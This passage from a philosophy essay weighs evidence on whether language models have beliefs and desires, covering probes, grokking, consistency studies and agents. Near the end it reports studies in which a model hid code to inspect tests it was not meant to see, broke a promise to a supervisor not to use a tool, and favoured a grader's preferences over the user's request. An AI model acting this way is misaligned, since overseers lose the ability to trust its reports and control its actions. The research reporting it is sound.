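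Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies, two of them weak. They say the critics' argument would also count against people, who learn a great deal by picking up patterns. But people also act on things and find out when they are wrong, which the critics think LLMs can't do.

Goldstein and Levinstein also list abilities that models weren't explicitly trained for, such as learning a new task from a few examples. These abilities are less surprising than they sound. As Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism*, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is already a logic exercise, and the training text contains many such exercises. Goldstein and Levinstein also count programming as an ability that models picked up without being trained on it, but the study they cite, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested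 models that were trained on code.

Goldstein and Levinstein's other two replies are strongest together. Representing the world could be a good way to predict text, since it is easier to continue a physics textbook if you know some physics. Researchers have also found structured representations inside the networks. Similarly, evolution favours whatever helps toads reproduce, yet toads' visual states can be about prey.

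#### Selected for text or for the world?

The hardest objection to answer is that training selected these states for tracking patterns in text, and that they match the world only because the text does. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland, even though it predicts what people write as accurately as before. The first phase of training rewards only the accuracy of those predictions.

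This doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of Poland. The model might store which city is really the capital and use that to predict what people will write, or it might store only which words go together. Othello-GPT can't help decide between these possibilities, because in Othello the text settles all the facts about the board.

Williams proposes a test that could show whether a model represents facts or only word statistics. The two probably differ in some cases. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could edit a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then do the same for the word statistics, and see which change helps the model more. For a model that has only learned to predict text, "helps" has to mean "improves its predictions".

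Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They shifted two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models got worse at identifying each city's country. But they scored the models on true answers instead of probable text, and didn't make the comparison with word statistics.

The case for representation is stronger for ChatGPT than for a model trained only on prediction. When people rate answers for truthfulness during fine-tuning, the model may learn to give an answer partly because it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can give a model the function of representing the world accurately, as does Williams. Raters can be wrong, and one who had missed the news about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". But the rater's opinion is still about Poland rather than word frequencies, and rewards based on whether a program runs don't depend on anyone's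 opinion.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, learning from feedback can give a system's states content without evolution, if those states reliably guide successful behaviour. On a theory like that, the parrot argument fails as a general argument against LLMs. Whether it works against models trained only to predict text depends on experiments like those Williams describes.

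### Memorization

In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his son needs surgery, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that LLMs kept answering that the surgeon was the mother, even in a version where the mother had died. Mistakes like this can make it seem that LLMs store vast numbers of answers and stretch them to fit new questions.

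Goldstein and Levinstein first point out that memorization counts against the claim that a model represents anything only if representation requires reasoning as well as carrying information. Their main evidence that networks do more than memorize is a study of arithmetic.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the clock starts again after 12. You can get the same answer by turning the hour hand nine twelfths of a circle and then another five twelfths. The network's circle had 113 numbers instead of 12, so 55 + 71 = 126 came out as 13.

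The network had learned to add by turning the hand of a clock. It converts each number *a* into the sine and cosine of an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* sets how fast the hand moves. It then combines the two angles using the trigonometric identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. On a single clock, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five clocks with different speeds. Only the right answer does well on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five speeds from the network's calculation, it did no better than chance. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than the intact network.

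The network memorised answers first. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible sums, about 3,800. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. The clock method had been developing alongside the memorised answers since about pass 1,400, although the change looks sudden. Training penalised large weights, and the clock method needs less weight than a long list of answers, so training eventually removed the list. Without that penalty or something like it, the network never learned to generalise.

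The study proves that a network can begin by memorizing and end up with a general method, but it gives little evidence about ChatGPT. Goldstein and Levinstein call the network an LLM, but it was not trained on any language. Its training also covered nearly a third of all possible questions thousands of times, which no chatbot's training could do. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more mechanisms on much harder tasks. Even on this task, as *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes, some transformers learn a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm. Similar delayed learning occurs outside arithmetic, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the fullest demonstrations come from controlled settings like this one.

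Claims about chatbots therefore need evidence from chatbots themselves, and their mistakes are hard to interpret. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the surgeon riddle may cause LLMs to make a similar mistake by prompting a familiar answer too quickly. If so, the mistake doesn't show that LLMs can't reason. Successes are also hard to interpret, because companies rarely disclose their training data and nobody has settled how different a question must be from that data to count as new.

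### Changing one's mind

Grace Helton argued in 2018 that if you can't change what you believe, you don't believe it. She reasoned that believers ought to give up a belief when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do. This seems to imply that LLMs have no beliefs, because their weights stay fixed after training.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that LLMs learn within a conversation. If you tell a model Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities and then ask about Marie Curie's, it will often do better than it would without those facts. But this is a poor example, because the extra facts show the model what kind of answer you want and aren't evidence against anything it believed. A better example is Cappelen and Dever's, in which ChatGPT accepts a correction about who wrote a book.

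Even then, the change is usually gone by the next conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too. They also suggest that Helton's argument might allow an LLM's activations to be beliefs even if the information in its weights isn't. This answers the objection, but it means ChatGPT would have beliefs about Paris only while it was processing a prompt that activated its information about Paris.

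### Meaning without a mind

The octopus argument was originally about understanding language, which is easily confused with having a mind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that an LLM's words could refer to things as long as the LLM belongs to our linguistic community, whatever its psychology. Others compare LLMs to libraries, which are full of meaningful sentences but have no thoughts.

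Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that comparing LLMs to libraries can't explain everything LLMs write. A library passes on what its authors meant. But if an LLM makes up a new name for something, no earlier author can have given the name its meaning, so the LLM would have to be a speaker in its own right. A sceptic could answer that the new name means nothing until a person starts using it. The argument also doesn't apply to most of what chatbots write, because most of it contains no such names.

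### Two ways to debunk

Deflationists deny that it is right to attribute mental states to LLMs. Grzankowski and colleagues sort deflationists' arguments into two types. In robustness arguments, deflationists point to a model's failures, such as on the surgeon riddle, and conclude that it lacks the ability its successes suggested. In etiological arguments, they start from how a model was made or how it works, and conclude either that we don't need mental states to explain its behaviour or that it can't have any.

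Those who say we don't need representations to explain what a model writes, because it just predicts the next word, assume that the two explanations compete. Brain cells explain why Anna's hand closed on the umbrella, but it is still true that she took it because she expected rain. "It's just predicting the next word" would also be true whatever the model wrote, so we can't use it to predict which tests the model will pass. Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for a model's claims to have conscious experiences, which its training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain.

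Their own view, "modest inflationism", is that people's habit of attributing mental states to LLMs gives some support for doing so, though further evidence could overturn it. They would attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to LLMs, but would be much more careful about consciousness. An LLM might have what they call "F-beliefs", which meet Fodor's representationalist definition of belief. Human belief may involve more, but they think an F-belief would still be a genuine mental state.

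The appeal to habit is the weaker part of this argument, because developers train chatbots on human writing and reward them for replies that people like, so chatbots would sound as if they had minds whether or not they did. The idea of F-beliefs is more useful, but it leaves open whether any LLM has states with the right causal role.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more recent sceptical argument. It grants that LLMs can develop states that systematically track the world, citing the Othello and map experiments, but objects that they acquire these states by predicting text and not through physical action, social life or inquiry that aims at truth. These are what matter on externalist theories, which hold that meaning depends on a speaker's relations to the world and to other speakers.

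Externalism doesn't clearly support the sceptic, though. Mandelkern and Linzen also appeal to a speaker's relations to other speakers, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The objection applies better to a model trained only on text than to ChatGPT, whose answers people have corrected.

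## Whether language models act stably enough to have beliefs and desires

A state inside ChatGPT could represent Paris accurately without being a belief, because beliefs also work together with desires to guide action. So Goldstein and Levinstein also ask how language models act, but they reach no verdict on this question.

### Beliefs and desires as a package

For interpretationists, who care only about behaviour, Goldstein and Levinstein use Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions of belief and desire. To desire something is to tend to do what would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to do what would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Each state is defined in terms of the other, so a system has both or neither.

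Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix an online shop that prints the wrong date on some invoices. The agent opens the file that converts time zones, changes a line and runs the tests. You would expect this from something that wants the invoices to be right and believes the time-zone code is at fault. If the mistake is in the database, the edit fails, but the belief still explains why the agent made it. When the agent then starts reading the database code, its belief has changed, but it still wants the invoices to be right.

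A single edit would fit other explanations too. An agent that wanted the invoices to stay wrong, and believed the time-zone code had nothing to do with them, might make the same edit as a distraction. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that you can make any behaviour look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. He concludes that we have to judge a system against what a rational agent in its position would believe. Watching for longer also helps, because each time the agent goes back to look for the fault, it gets harder to maintain that it wants the invoices to stay wrong.

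Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that LLMs are not rational enough to think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that someone who reasons badly is still thinking.

### Can a text generator act?

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that an LLM doesn't act because, by itself, it only produces text. They reply that some models already control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, connects a language model to a robot arm that can pick out a bag of potato chips from other things on a counter on request. They also think that producing text is enough, since a person who could interact with the world only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. This seems right, because typing can have real effects, such as resigning from a job or emptying a bank account.

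Goldstein and Levinstein's earliest evidence of goal-directed action comes from economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) found that the older of two ChatGPT models offered more if it had previously played the responder. The newer model's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as a responder if it had previously played the proposer.

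Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory to deal with other players. The evidence for that is weak, because swapping roles doesn't change the payoffs, so game theory gives no obvious reason for the new offers. The models may simply have learned from text that people become more considerate after being in someone else's place. A sceptic could also cite the result as evidence of instability, since the earlier conversation changed how the models played.

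Agents that carry out long tasks are much better evidence of stability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, this was about an hour in March 2025, and it has grown rapidly since. Most of the tasks involve software. A model that lost track of its goal every few steps couldn't finish the longer ones, so the best agents must at least be able to keep to a goal throughout a long task.

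### Doubts about agents

Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate to say that agents have beliefs and desires, partly because users set the agents' goals. But employees can want to finish a job that someone else assigned them, and Stalnaker's definition places no condition on where a tendency came from.

Models also do things that nobody asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its submissions to find out about tests it wasn't supposed to see. It is hard to say whether the model had a goal of its own or was pursuing the assigned one too eagerly. Either way, the user's instructions don't fully explain what it did.

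They also have doubts because current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, but this isn't true of all agents. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a language model attached to a growing record of what it has seen and done. The program retrieves relevant memories, and the model uses them to plan the day. One inhabitant, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked them what activities they would like.

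Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are much more confident than Goldstein and Levinstein, and conclude that agents like these have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories they consider, including every viable form of interpretationism. Their case is easier in one respect, because the program stores an agent's beliefs and goals as sentences and feeds them to the model when it plans. But a stored sentence that starts with "You desire" is a desire only if the model reliably acts on it, so their argument still depends on stability.

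Goldstein and Levinstein's remaining doubt is also about stability. They cite Raphaël Millière, who argues that the training meant to make models behave well gives them only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. An agent's behaviour depends on its original training, its fine-tuning, and instructions from the developer and the user, and these have no clear order of priority.

### How unstable are the models?

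Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in how you ask a question can make an LLM behave very differently. This instability makes it hard to see the LLM's actions as different ways of pursuing one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires, and they call for more research on it.

Some of that research now exists. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher.

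Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses for each case. Three were probability estimates, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the chance of illness is above one in three. Screening is worthwhile above the same threshold if missing an illness is twice as bad as screening a healthy person. A model with a settled opinion should give matching answers.

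Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number, the model's degree of belief, underlay all 16 responses to a case. They estimated it from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Those models also tended to be more reluctant when a decision was presented as a bet, a tendency that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

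This is good evidence that the best models' answers depend on more than the wording of the question. But Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and most of the prompts specified the stakes or the rule to follow, so the study provides a lot of evidence about belief but little about desire. Very simple systems could also pass its test. A risk calculator that gave each patient one score and compared it with different cut-offs would be perfectly consistent, but few people would say it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that LLMs have beliefs.

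In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would stick to five basic facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round, through 20 turns of argument and social pressure that gave no evidence against them. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Every model at some point accepted a falsehood or declined to judge. The newer models held out longer and resisted appeals to friendship better, but they still gave way to doubts about whether they could know anything.

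Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs, even if it later returned to its original answer. They also didn't test people with the same conversations. Under persistent questioning, someone might admit that they can't be sure the Earth is round, and then book a round-the-world flight. On Stalnaker's definition, that person still believes the Earth is round, because they act as if it is. Sokol and colleagues tested only what models say. If a model agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 but went on writing correct accounting software, there would be a good case that it still believed 2 + 2 = 4.

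A strong model tends to give consistent answers however you phrase the question, but you can argue it out of them, so the two studies don't conflict.

### A new agent in every session

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers to the worry about instability. The first is that every session with an LLM creates a separate agent. If a chatbot wrote you a poem yesterday and is playing chess with you today, you have dealt with two agents, and only the second wants to beat you.

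Smolin and Wilder's results partly support this. They had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. But responses that followed one line of reasoning helped to predict responses that followed another, so the supposedly separate agents have a lot in common.

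This answer risks explaining away any inconsistency by treating it as the appearance of a new agent. It also doesn't account for Sokol and colleagues' results, because their models changed position within one conversation.

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman develop the interpretationist approach further in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman agree that attributing beliefs and desires to a model as a whole doesn't predict its behaviour well. They look instead for something whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is the model running in a single conversation, a persona the model adopts, or something else.

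### One goal behind all the answers

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that LLMs are more stable than they look. A model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because different things please them. Its contradictions would then be lies and wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

On this view, the model can still have beliefs, but they are much harder to discover. Suppose a chatbot tells you that your business plan is sound. It may believe this, or it may say so only to please you. If you then express doubts and it agrees that the plan is weak, you may have persuaded it, or it may still be trying to please you. More conversations like this won't settle the matter, because both explanations fit whatever it says. You would have to change what the model thinks someone wants, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour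 changes.

Højmark and colleagues did this for a related goal in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They wanted to know whether models try to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI leaders who prefer double ones. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy then used single quotation marks in its code more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leaders'.

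The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume users liked it too, and follow the grader's preference to help them.

Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average, across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

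This experiment comes closer to meeting Stalnaker's definition than the economic games do. The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader, and its actions changed as they would if it wanted the grader's approval. The result also supports Millière's worry, since the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward.

But the goal doesn't seem to be pleasing the user. When a user asked one late version for a random odd number, it noticed a stray piece of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. And when the documents set users against a made-up EU law on coding style, the models showed little preference either way. (The "users" in those documents were programmers in general, so this doesn't rule out a wish to please whoever is typing.)

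The experiments also don't show that ChatGPT has one goal in all its conversations. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 that the public didn't use, mostly on tasks that involved code. They say that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. Their method also can't be used to determine whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

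Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists, who hold that a belief is an internal representation with the right causal role. Researchers can examine and edit everything inside an LLM, while its behaviour provides much less evidence than a person's does. Behavioural evidence is less limited now that agents work on long tasks.

Representationalists can also use the evidence that LLMs represent the world, but they still need to show that these representations guide behaviour as beliefs do, together with something like desires. Instability is a problem for them too, because a representation that affects the model's answer under one wording but not under another isn't functioning as a belief.

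Even a model that represents Paris and France might not take it to be true that Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for an internal mark that separates sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. They set four standards for such a mark, each of which it could meet to a greater or lesser degree:

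- **Accuracy:** The mark should usually be right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence:** A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its mark.
- **Uniformity:** The same kind of mark should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
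- **Use:** The model should rely on the mark when it works out what to write.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that a language model marks sentences as true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model marked a sentence as true. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a mark for "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as a mark for truth. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave open whether LLMs mark sentences as true.

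Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested models against all four standards. In large models, their probes were good at telling true sentences from false ones. Editing the activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied material also worked consistently across subjects. But coherence, the standard the earlier probes had failed, was only moderate. The four standards also concern only belief, so a model could meet all four without having desires.
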